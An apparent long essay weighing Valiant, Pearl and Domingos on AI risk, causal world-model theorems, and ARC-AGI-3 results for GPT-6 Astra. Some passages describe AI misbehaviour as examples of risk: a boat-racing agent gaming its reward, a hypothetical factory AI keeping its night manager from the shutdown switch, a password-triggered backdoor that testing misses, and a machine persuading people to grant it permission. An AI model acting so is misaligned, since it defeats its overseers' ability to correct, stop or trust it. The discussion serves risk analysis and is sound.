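Valiant's definition of educability deliberately leaves out what we share with other animals, including emotions. An educable machine therefore needn't want anything, whereas Pearl thinks that general intelligence requires curiosity and that curiosity brings a drive for control. A purely educable machine would answer questions and apply its knowledge when asked.

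*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as if it had preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can reason this way even if the machine has no desires of its own.

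They are right about systems that developers train to reach goals. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets and catching fire, and never finished the race. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players. We can predict that it will circle again without supposing that it enjoys points. The researchers understood the learning method well but didn't expect this result.

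Educability would make such a system more capable of causing trouble. Suppose a machine's task is to keep a factory running. It learns from experience that the factory stops when its control program is off, and from a manual that the night manager can turn the program off. By chaining these two harmless facts, the machine can find a reason to keep the night manager away from the switch. This is the argument from instrumental convergence again, which applies to a system with a goal, some knowledge and the ability to plan. Valiant's second and third abilities supply the knowledge and the planning.

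So whether capable machines stay harmless depends on what developers train them to do, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that complete tasks by themselves. Bengio told Fortune that machines much smarter than us with "preservation goals" of their own would be dangerous. Valiant tends to assume that computers normally have no goals, while Bengio thinks somebody has to engineer them that way. Bengio wants to build "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals. In January he told Goldman (2026) that his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". Critics mentioned by 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers non-profit that interviewed him in April, reply that other systems are advancing so fast that his may come too late to matter.

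### Who decides whether to allow it

Nearly everyone who fears a takeover would agree that people have to build the machines and connect them to things that matter. In that sense Valiant's "only if we allow it" restates the problem, because the dispute is about whether people will allow it. He does have a point against fatalism, since nothing forces us to hand over control. But that isn't very reassuring, because many people will make that choice and not all of them are careful.

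*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) reports that the head of an AI company told Stuart Russell the firms are in an arms race that none of them can leave. The man thought only government could stop it, and he didn't expect that to happen without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The story is second-hand and the man is anonymous, but a simple calculation also shows that most of us can be careful and still not get what we want. If each of ten companies, deciding separately, has a 95 percent chance of refusing to give a machine dangerous powers in a given year, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 60 percent. The remaining 40 percent is not the chance of catastrophe, because the machine might behave well or someone might stop it.

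Valiant told Carroll that people are "very easy prey" to false theories because we absorb what others tell us far more easily than we can check it. He regards this as a basic human weakness, older than any technology. A machine that can explain things persuasively could therefore mislead people into giving it permission, and by Valiant's standard we would have allowed it.

### Does an educable machine choose its own beliefs?

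Valiant points out that human trainers pick the examples today's systems learn from. But a machine that works alone and keeps learning will encounter contradictory information, so it needs what he calls a belief choice policy, a way to decide which information may change its behaviour. He writes that such policies would have to be "carefully crafted" and that a failure could severely compromise the machine.

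People's own policies on whom to believe or obey are a mixed guide. When two adults give a child different names for a strange object, children up to the age of three believe the more familiar adult, even one they know has been wrong before. By five they prefer the one with the better record. But in Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, most of the adult volunteers went on giving what they thought were painful electric shocks because a man in authority told them to.

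Each simple policy for deciding what to believe has a safety drawback. A machine that believes only its owner is safe from strangers but not from a malicious owner. One that accepts only what fits its existing beliefs is hard for strangers to corrupt, but also hard for its designers to correct when they discover a mistake. If a machine believes whatever it reads, anyone who can send it an email can teach it something. Valiant also describes machines that test new beliefs by experimenting in the world. They would be harder to fool, but also closer to Pearl's restless robot baby.

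The designers choose the machine's initial policy, but Valiant lists that policy among the features that education may change, so a machine could learn from one teacher to stop trusting another. He said on the Mindscape podcast that people can very easily educate machines "to do things you don't want done". His remedy is to choose the lessons well, but he also thinks that nobody knows which beliefs would be best to teach, even to people.

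## Pedro Domingos's mockery of AI doom and of the pause letter

Domingos worries less than Valiant about what people might teach a machine, because he thinks that whoever writes its goal stays in charge of it. He expects human-level AI to arrive one day, and in *Pedro Domingos* (2024), an interview about his novel, he called AI "the defining technology of our time". He finds the idea of AI wiping us out funny, but he has arguments behind his jokes.

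### The jokes

In 2015, the year he published *The Master Algorithm*, Domingos said the problem with machines was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". The University of Washington's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of artificial intelligence* (2015) reported the remark, along with the milder point that strong AI was a long way off but would require safeguards. Domingos said nearly the same thing to Kwang (2018) of Channel NewsAsia.

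When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Domingos tweeted that it was meant for April Fools' Day and that a glitch had released it too soon. Calum Chace, who interviewed him for a podcast that April, recorded the tweet in *Pedro Domingos*. Later that year Domingos called the letter "a piece of hysteria" in a debate on Canadian television, which the Rotman School of Management published in condensed form. When TRT World asked him to respond to Connor Leahy, who had warned of an apocalypse caused by rogue AI, Domingos said AI was a tool that could extend human abilities.

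In Domingos's 2024 satire *2040*, a failing start-up runs an AI called PresiBot for president as a publicity stunt. PresiBot is buggy and makes things up, so the book extends his 2015 joke that a machine may end up in charge despite being stupid. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he enjoyed the book but complained that Domingos had replaced the real Republican party with a moderate one he would have preferred.

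### "Checking the solutions is easy"

Domingos gave his main argument for staying calm on the podcast. It runs roughly like this:

1. People write the objective function, the formula that scores what a learning system does, and the system works to improve that score.
2. It may adopt sub-goals that nobody wrote, but people can keep checking its output, and checking a solution is much easier than finding one.
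3. So a powerful AI need not mean that people lose control.

He compares the objective function to a steering wheel, since a driver needn't understand the engine.

People can write the wrong formula, as OpenAI did with the boat that went round in circles for points. Domingos partly accepts this, since he says the debate should be about how to optimise the function. But a system can also learn the wrong goal from the right formula. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score in every training level, so training could not distinguish them, just as observation cannot distinguish coin models A and B.

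The podcast episode *Against pausing AI research, with Pedro Domingos* (2023) also covered two examples from biology. People bred wolves into dogs that pose no threat to us, which supports Domingos's view. The second example counts against it, because evolution favoured ancestors who had many children, but their descendants use contraception. The dog example is less relevant because breeders were always cleverer than the animals.

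The second step is a better argument, and it comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a university has to fit 40 exams into three sessions so that no student has two at once. There are about 12 billion billion possible timetables, and nobody knows a method that always finds a valid one quickly. But anyone can check a finished timetable by going through the list of students once.

This works because somebody can say exactly what a correct timetable is, which nobody can do for "good advice" or "a fair sentence". It also works because the check covers a single answer, whereas "this system is safe" is a claim about everything the system might ever do. One harmful response is easy to confirm, but showing that there are none can be very hard. For example, if a program misbehaves only when it receives a particular 64-bit password, a tester trying a billion passwords a second could need almost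 600 years to try them all. Reading an ordinary program's code might reveal the password sooner, but nobody can yet read the weights of a large network that way.

A check also has to come before the harm. In August 2026 the Cato Institute (2026) discussed a test of frontier models that had gone wrong and recommended that evaluators use the post-mortem to contain such models better. This is sensible, but a post-mortem happens after the failure.

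Domingos speculated to Chace that most people might one day work full time checking that AI systems still follow their objectives. This conflicts with his claim that checking is easy, because an easy task would not need so many people.

### "Stupid AI is unsafe AI"

Domingos also argues that AI already harms people because incompetent systems make decisions about them, such as who gets a loan or goes to jail. He says smarter systems would decide better, so the way to make AI safer is to make it smarter, and a pause would work against that.

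The premise about today's harm is sound, and some of the people he mocks would agree with it. The next step is weaker, partly because people give more work to systems that perform better. If a lender's software gets 10 percent of 100,000 decisions wrong, it makes 10,000 mistakes. If an improved version gets only 2 percent wrong, and lenders therefore use it for a million decisions, it makes 20,000. These figures are invented, and loan officers might have made more mistakes on the same million decisions. But total harm can rise even as each decision becomes safer.

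"Smart" covers both knowing more and having better aims. Domingos has the first in mind, since GPT-4 would give fewer wrong answers if it knew more. But a cleverer boat program would collect points faster and still never finish the race. His slogan therefore applies to errors of ignorance, and for errors of aim he has to rely on his steering wheel argument. If talk of a takeover is absurd because AI is stupid, then making AI smarter, as he wants, would remove that reassurance.

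He could reply that this is a problem for the distant future. He told Chace that AGI would take "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude", or between ten and a thousand years. According to Chace, he also thinks AGI is about as likely to arrive within ten years as he is to be struck by lightning. These estimates are inconsistent. The chance of being struck by lightning is roughly one in a million a year, or one in 100,000 over ten years. If we assume he is 95 percent sure of his range and put half of the remaining 5 percent below ten years, the chance of AGI within a decade is 1 in 40, about 2,500 times higher. He probably meant neither figure literally, but anyone using his view in an estimate has to choose one.

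### Does a pause cost more than the danger?

Domingos asked on television whether we want a cure for cancer "years from now or yesterday". He argues that AI may bring enormous benefits and that the danger is remote, and concludes that pauses and restrictions will do more harm than the danger they are meant to prevent.

Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so a six-month pause that delayed a complete cure by six months would lead to about five million deaths. Extinction would kill eight billion. On this count, the pause would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 1,600. The real threshold is probably lower, because the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and AI may not cure cancer. To reject the pause, Domingos therefore needs either a very small probability of extinction, which he has never stated in a usable form, or a reason to think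 the pause would achieve nothing.

Domingos told Chace it was laughable to think that experts and regulators could make AI safe beyond reasonable doubt in six months, when we still don't agree on how to regulate the internet after half a century. This is his best objection to the letter, and someone who takes extinction very seriously could accept it. The letter did say "at least" six months, but an open-ended pause would have greater downsides.

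He also argues that criminals and hostile governments will keep improving their AI whatever the good actors do, so a pause would be like freezing the design of police cars while criminals drive faster ones. The Cato Institute argued similarly in 2026 that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders. Jérémie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, answered part of this in the television debate. The most capable models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and he thinks this gives governments ways to stop them from spreading. Few criminals could pay for that, so they mostly use models built by large companies. Domingos's comparison applies much better to hostile states, which can afford to train their own models.

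Domingos said that governments should regulate cars, planes and particular uses of AI, but that regulating AI itself would be like regulating quantum mechanics. A trained model is more like an engine than a law of physics, though, because a company builds, owns and sells it. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Toronto who had signed the pause letter, proposed that companies register their models with the government, as people register cars. Registration would cost little, and it would avoid Domingos's main objection to early rules, which was that we don't know what future AI will look like. Domingos proposed that governments have their own AI to deal with the companies' systems, and Hadfield agreed.

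### Are the worried people furthest from the work?

Some of Domingos's jabs are factual claims. He said that the people most hysterical about AI are "furthest from actually using it in practice". The quotation site Quotewise also attributes to him an undated remark that doomers' scenarios seem more far-fetched as people get more familiar with AI.

The people who build the largest models are harder for Domingos to dismiss. Harris said that people emphasize the danger more the closer they are to the leading laboratories. In 2026 employees of those laboratories published an open letter asking for the ability to pace AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and fears extinction, praised the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, partly because it did not spell out the full scope of the threat. Signing it therefore doesn't show that someone fears extinction. People who already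 worried about AI may also be more likely to take such jobs, so the letter can't show that familiarity increases fear. It is still evidence against the claim that only outsiders are alarmed.

Domingos also said that most AI researchers do not think AI poses an existential threat. Harris replied that 48 percent of researchers in a recent poll put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Both claims can be true, because the other 52 percent put it lower. Such polls are disputed. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in one because its question about extinction didn't specify a mechanism.

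### Critics who gave reasons, and the British letter

Other researchers criticised the pause letter without making fun of it. Singh complained that it offered too little on concrete dangers. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, objected that it cited her work, which was about the risks of existing systems. She had argued that AI could already influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make those risks worse.

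Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher who did his doctorate under Jordan, responded similarly to the May statement. In *Existential Risk?* he said he didn't get it, but he also said he really respected scientists who had signed, and called for a real conversation about realistic risks.

Dietterich and Horvitz had explained their scepticism in enough detail for readers to dispute it in a 2015 column for *Communications of the ACM*. They doubted that machines could set off a runaway chain reaction of intelligence, because complexity theory suggests that learning and reasoning have limits. But they took seriously the risk of a machine that follows instructions too literally, such as a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible.

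In July 2023 BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, published an open letter against "A.I. doom" with more than 1,370 signatures. *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the signers declared AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". They included company founders and chief executives as well as academics, so the total doesn't measure opinion among machine-learning researchers. People who fear extinction think we may get those critical decisions wrong, and the signers didn't say what would happen then.

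They agreed with Domingos that the danger is not existential, and BCS said that the pause was unrealistic and would help bad actors. But they wanted strong regulation, and the head of BCS wanted licensed professionals to build AI, whereas Domingos opposes regulating AI as such.

### What a joke can show

The April Fools' tweet shows that Domingos thinks the danger is small. But it fits a probability of 1 in 200 as well as 1 in a billion, which would justify very different policies, and it contains no premise to check. Domingos could still be right, since being rude about a claim doesn't make it true.

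An expert's mockery of a warning is weaker evidence against it if the expert would have mocked it even if it were true. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher with ten years in the field wrote that he had once assumed his colleagues had good reasons not to worry, but had come to think the main reasons were cultural and historical. After several waves of hype had come to nothing, he wrote, most of them had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded.

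A reader who gives the danger a 5 percent chance of being real might expect an expert like Domingos to joke about it 80 percent of the time if it were not real and 60 percent of the time if it were. His joke should then lower her estimate only to about 3.8 percent. If he instead published an argument that survived a year of criticism, which she would expect half the time if the danger were not real and 5 percent of the time if it were, her estimate should fall to about 0.5 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why an argument that could have failed is much stronger evidence than a joke, which can't be refuted.

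Mockery also affects what other people are willing to say. Max Tegmark, who organised the pause letter, told The Guardian (2023) that people had been afraid of looking like "scare-mongering luddites". If so, the apparent consensus before the letter existed partly because some people kept quiet. Domingos also made personal remarks at times. Asked about Hinton's warnings, he called Hinton a great researcher but "an anarchist from way back and a bit other-worldly", which has no bearing on whether Hinton is right.

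The case for mockery is that nobody has time to rebut everything. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or attempts to square the circle. It had no proof that either was impossible, and the proof about the circle came only in 1882, but it had examined many failures and it was right. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron lists failed alarms about technology, including a 1946 warning from Einstein's committee that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". He also lists failed dismissals, such as that of the computer executive who saw no reason in 1977 for anyone to have a computer at home. Past false alarms are less reassuring about extinction than about other predictions, because nobody would survive to record a correct warning of extinction.

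Domingos can't fully rely on the Academy's excuse, because he thinks people will eventually build the machine in question. He also gave his reasons on the podcast, so it would be unfair to say that he only jokes.

*Common Sense on AI*, in American Affairs, quotes LeCun among the veterans who mocked fears of AI doom. He said that before we get to "God-like AI" we will need to get through "Dog-like AI". This implies that we will have a warning, because machines will reach the level of a dog first. But AI has not gained abilities in the order that animals did. Chatbots were passing law exams in 2023, when no robot could find its way around an unfamiliar house as well as a dog.

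## Whether current AI systems have causal models

A chatbot that passes a law exam may have worked out how the law applies, or it may be repeating what lawyers have written about similar cases. Pearl's raw-data test would distinguish between these possibilities for questions about cause and effect, because the machine gets patients' records and some experiments to run but no articles. He proposed it on The Peterman Pod after the host suggested that people might one day mistake a machine for a human from its text messages alone.

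Under a strict reading, no language model can take this test, because developers train language models on articles. A fairer version gives the machine a problem that nobody has written about and tests whether it can predict the result of an action that isn't in the records. Pearl also described a system that would combine a language model's ability to learn from samples with the mathematics of interventions and counterfactuals, and he saw no obstacle to such a system reaching AGI.

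Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems showing that a system that performs well enough in enough situations must contain much of the information in a causal model, however it was trained.

### When the environment changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that sees some facts, makes one decision and gets a score. Somebody then changes the environment by forcing a variable to some value, shifting or swapping its values, or picking one of several such changes at random with known odds. The agent knows what the change is but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret is the gap between its average score and the best possible average score.

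The theorem covers an agent with no regret after any such change to any variable. Anyone who can query that agent's decisions can work out the whole causal diagram of the variables that affect its score, including its probabilities.

The two coin models, A and B, show how the proof works. X drives Y in model A and Y drives X in model B, but observation alone cannot distinguish them. Suppose an agent must bet on Y, knowing that we will force Y to be 0 with probability q and otherwise force X to be 1. If A is true, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.9(1 − q), so a perfect agent bets on 1 until q reaches 4/9 and on 0 after that. If B is true, the chance is 0.5(1 − q), so the agent bets on 0 as soon as q is above zero. We ask for its bet at many values of q and note where it switches. If it switches at 4/9, we can calculate that forcing X to be 1 gives Y a 0.5/(1 − 4/9), or 0.9, chance of being 1. The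 agent could not have bet correctly without that number, even though it never stated it.

Real agents have some regret. Richens and Everitt proved that errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to regret when regret is small, and that weak causal links may be missing from the diagram. They also reconstructed models from agents' decisions in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. The reverse of the theorem holds too, since an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any of these changes.

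The result supports Pearl's long-standing claim that human-level AI needs causal reasoning, but it is conditional on a system coping with every change to every variable. Nobody has shown that any existing system does this, and a system that copes with only some changes may have a patchy model. The theorem also assumes that the decision does not affect the environment, which is true for a radiologist who labels an X-ray but not for a surgeon. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove this assumption, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, does so.

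The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data can't distinguish between two causal models, no agent can learn from it which is true, and the theorem then implies that the agent will make mistakes after some change in its environment. Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment with side effects. She can't learn by experimenting on the patients, so she has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

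### When the goals change

In the second theorem, the environment stays the same and the agent gets new goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assumed an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a chain of up to n steps, such as "reach the door, then press the bell", or a choice between such chains. The agent only has to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

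The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways, and we observe which way it chooses. Suppose each pull of a lever turns a lamp green with a probability we don't know. We tell a robot to pull the lever 100 times and get either "green more than k times" or "green at most k times", first stepping left or right to show which it is trying for. If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect robot will choose "more than k" for every k below 70 and "at most k" from 70 up. We can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a complete table of what each action leads to.

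The error in each entry is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability and P̂ the one we recover. For an outcome that happens half the time, this gives:

| Steps in the goal (n) | Success compared with the best agent | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 90% | 0.07 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 10% | 0.02 |

Surprisingly, the agent in the last row must have an accurate model of what its actions do, even though it succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, because it does so on very long tasks. The model can still be poor for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, the agent in the first row could misjudge its probability by up to 0.005, five times the probability itself.

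Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also proved that the theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next moment, because such an agent can be perfect at its task without its choices revealing how likely any outcome is. They said the theorem shows that the information is in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem covers only environments that the agent can see completely, a limit that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove.

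Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals. Suppose pressing a button makes a lamp light and a buzzer sound at the same instant. An agent that only gets new goals needs to know that the button produces both, but not whether the lamp sets off the buzzer. If somebody takes out the bulb, the agent needs to know that too in order to predict whether the buzzer will still sound.

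### Near-perfect orbits and the wrong law of gravity

The theorems describe what a very capable agent must know, but not whether ordinary training, such as learning to predict the next item in a sequence, gives a network that knowledge. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law. Kepler could predict the positions very precisely from the shapes of the orbits. Newton explained the orbits by a force, and his law also answered questions that had nothing to do with orbits.

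For "What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next position. The model had 109 million weights, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, supplying 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

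They next trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

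This comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, because it may have had no way to find some of the masses. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path, so the positions hardly reveal a planet's mass except through the star's slight wobble. Jupiter shifts our sun by about 0.005 of the distance from the earth to the sun, and the transformer recorded positions in steps of about 0.014. But this explains only part of the failure, because three of the five formulas also leave out the distance to the star, which the positions did reveal.

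The researchers found the same thing in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers trained one further to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves. It had kept as much of the position as it needed for its original task. The researchers then gave board positions random labels, trained each network on a few of them, and checked whether it treated alike two games that had reached the same position. The transformer scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained transformer scored 0.71. Four other designs scored higher than their untrained versions, but none scored above 0.70.

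Kenneth Li and colleagues had earlier found a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello, and when they altered it, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Both findings can be true even though they seem to conflict, because a network may represent the board well enough to choose moves without relying on that representation when it learns something new. Learning something new is what matters for Pearl's test.

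So accurate prediction is poor evidence of a causal model. But the planet experiment doesn't show that no network can find one. Pablo Lemos and colleagues had already recovered Newton's law from orbital data with a network whose design they had adapted to the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examined why the forces had not emerged in the transformer and called the reason unclear. And a network trained only on coordinates is very different from a language model trained on physics textbooks and then on thousands of problems.

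### Quizzes about cause and effect

Researchers first tested language models mostly by asking them questions. In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues called the models "causal parrots". The models' training text contains many causal facts, such as that altitude affects temperature, so a model can repeat these without being able to work out a new one. In 2024 Richens and Everitt wrote that researchers still debated how models got their good scores on causal benchmarks.

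Two benchmarks from 2023 were designed to keep models from succeeding by repeating their training text. CLadder has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. The answers come from formal causal models, and some of the stories contradict common sense, so remembering facts helps less. GPT-4 got a little over 60 percent right, where guessing would get 50, and about 70 percent when the prompt led it through the steps of a causal calculation. In Corr2Cause, the model is given which variables are correlated and must decide whether a causal claim follows. Seventeen language models did little better than guessing. Extra training raised the scores a great deal, but much of the gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

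These results fit the parrot view well, but they come from models that are more than three years old. A quiz also differs from Pearl's test because the model gets a written summary instead of raw data and can't run an experiment.

A 2025 study by Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues tested language models on a task from child psychology, in which a box lights up when certain objects are on it. The models chose which objects to put on the box and then had to work out which ones mattered. They did well when any one of the right objects was enough. They struggled when it took two together, even when the evidence for that rule was just as good, and larger models and different prompts didn't eliminate the problem. Adults make the same mistake, so the models may have picked it up from human writing. That would be a small example of Pearl's complaint that language models take on the biases of the people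 whose writing they are trained on. But the models also ran experiments and often learned from them, which is more than the word "parrot" implies.

### Learning a game by playing it

The most demanding public test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Apart from the easy opening levels, each level is designed so that random play wins less than once in 10,000 tries. Most of the games are private so that developers can't train on them.

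Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The score compares the number of moves a machine makes with the number a good human player made on first seeing the game:

level score = (human moves / machine moves)²

The machine can earn a little extra for beating the person, and later levels count for more. A machine that needs 100 moves where the person needed 10 gets 1 percent for that level. In a game with five levels, a machine that finishes only the first, with twice as many moves as the person, gets 1.7 percent for the game. A machine can therefore make some progress and still score very low, but even so, the scores at release were very poor. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50 percent.

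Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of July. On 3 September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent under standard conditions and 99.9 percent under a second set.

### Why 99.9 percent is a different measurement

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows it the grid, passes on its moves and controls what information carries over to its next turn. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work.

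TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how much the harness affects the score. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapter, 34 points more than on the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The 99.9 percent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol played on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still an eightfold rise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a much higher score for Sol, 38.3 percent, when run with its own memory features. That is nearly five times 7.8, so the tripling in the title is probably relative to some other run.

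Whether the higher scores are legitimate depends on what the extra software contributes. The Foundation had found that a hand-made harness could raise Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 percent on one game but leave it at zero on another, because people had built their own knowledge of the first game into the harness. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, responded to OpenAI's results by ruling out such harnesses but accepting general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. On that view, the adapter score is a fair measure of what Astra can do, and the standard score is better for comparing it with other companies' models. The adapter score seems more relevant to the question of causal models, because scientists can also remember their experiments.

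### How close this comes to Pearl's test

ARC Prize reported that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It also reported that the model wrote out the rules of unfamiliar games as logic, in a compact shorthand of its own. Astra had to act to find these rules, and it could not have read them because the private games aren't on the internet. This is strong evidence that a current system can build a causal model of something new by experimenting on it.

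But Pearl asked for a scientist, and these games are much kinder than a hospital:

| | Pearl's patients | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing knowledge | Articles withheld | Private, unfamiliar games, but a model that has read the internet |
| Chance | The same treatment helps one patient and harms another | Replaying the same moves gives the same result |
| Hidden causes | Many, and some matter a great deal | Few, and a player can work them out |
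| Cost of an experiment | Months, money and possible harm | One key press |
| Who wrote the rules | Nobody | A designer who wanted people to find them within about 20 minutes |

The rows on chance and cost matter most. In the hypothetical hospital from Bareinboim and colleagues, treating everyone lowers survival from 40 percent to 25 percent. A trial needs roughly 150 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. In a game, pressing a key once is often enough to learn what it does. Some games also let a player undo a move and see what would have happened after a different one, which no doctor can do. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests the exploring and rule-finding parts of science well but hardly tests the statistical part. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reported that ARC Prize itself cautions that the benchmark is a limited test in closed environments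 and that saturating it doesn't prove AGI.

### What remains in dispute

A sceptic can still argue that Astra's skill may not carry over to messier problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, made this argument on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds such models, but called their robustness the key question and expected many failures on open-ended tasks. A sceptic can also suspect that the developers trained Astra on similar games. The Foundation believes that developers had trained models on tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks, on purpose or not. Google's Gemini 3 had used the benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned it. The private games differ from the public ones to make this harder, but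 a score alone can't rule it out.

Astra learned the rules of a private game, so sceptics can no longer say that these systems only summarise what people have written. Pearl came close to making that claim in 2026. His explanation still works for what a chatbot tells us about smoking, because people did the research first.

Astra's ability on this scale and the rules it wrote down can be used to argue that it has a model of some kind, but the theorem about general agents doesn't yet apply to it. That theorem covers agents that can reach many different goals in one environment, and each level of ARC-AGI-3 has a single goal. The 2024 theorem covers agents that cope when somebody changes the environment, and the benchmark's rules don't change without warning or explanation. Using the theorems would require testing Astra on both conditions, for instance by giving it a new goal in a game it has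 finished, or by telling it that one rule has changed and letting it play on without practice.

A simulated version of Pearl's test could resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. Researchers would generate an artificial disease with ten yes-or-no variables, some hidden causes and a lot of randomness, and give the variables meaningless names. The system would get the records of 10,000 patients and be allowed to run 20 small trials. It would then have to predict the results of untried interventions, including combinations. Each variable can be forced to 0, forced to 1 or left alone, which gives 59,049 possibilities, so 20 trials could cover only a tiny fraction of them. The researchers would compare the system's errors with those of a statistician who had the same data and the true causal diagram, and repeat the exercise on hundreds of diseases.

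Suppose the system did nearly as well as the statistician, even after the researchers changed one mechanism and told it which one. We might still not know how it did so, but that would no longer be a reason to doubt that it can reason about causes. Pearl would still care how it did so, since he wants to understand how people think. If it did well when the variables had names like "smoking" and "cancer" but badly when the names were meaningless, it would be relying on what people had already worked out, and Pearl would be right about language models.

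## Whether AI without causal models is less dangerous

Pearl believes today's AI systems understand cause and effect poorly, and at the end of his 2023 interview with Mackenzie he considered whether that might be good news. He had complained that ChatGPT slowed progress towards general AI by drawing money and effort away from "the correct way of doing AI". Mackenzie pointed out that Pearl had just called general AI something to worry about, so perhaps the delay was welcome. Pearl said he was "torn", and that maybe it was "a blessing that ChatGPT is so stupid and society is so intoxicated with it".

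Earlier in the interview he had described two dangers. The first is that dictators or greedy businesses could use a system like ChatGPT to distort information and control part of a population, which he said they could already do. The second is general AI, which he didn't know how anyone would control. His "blessing" applies only to the second danger, which it delays but doesn't solve.

### Why a causally blind system might be safer

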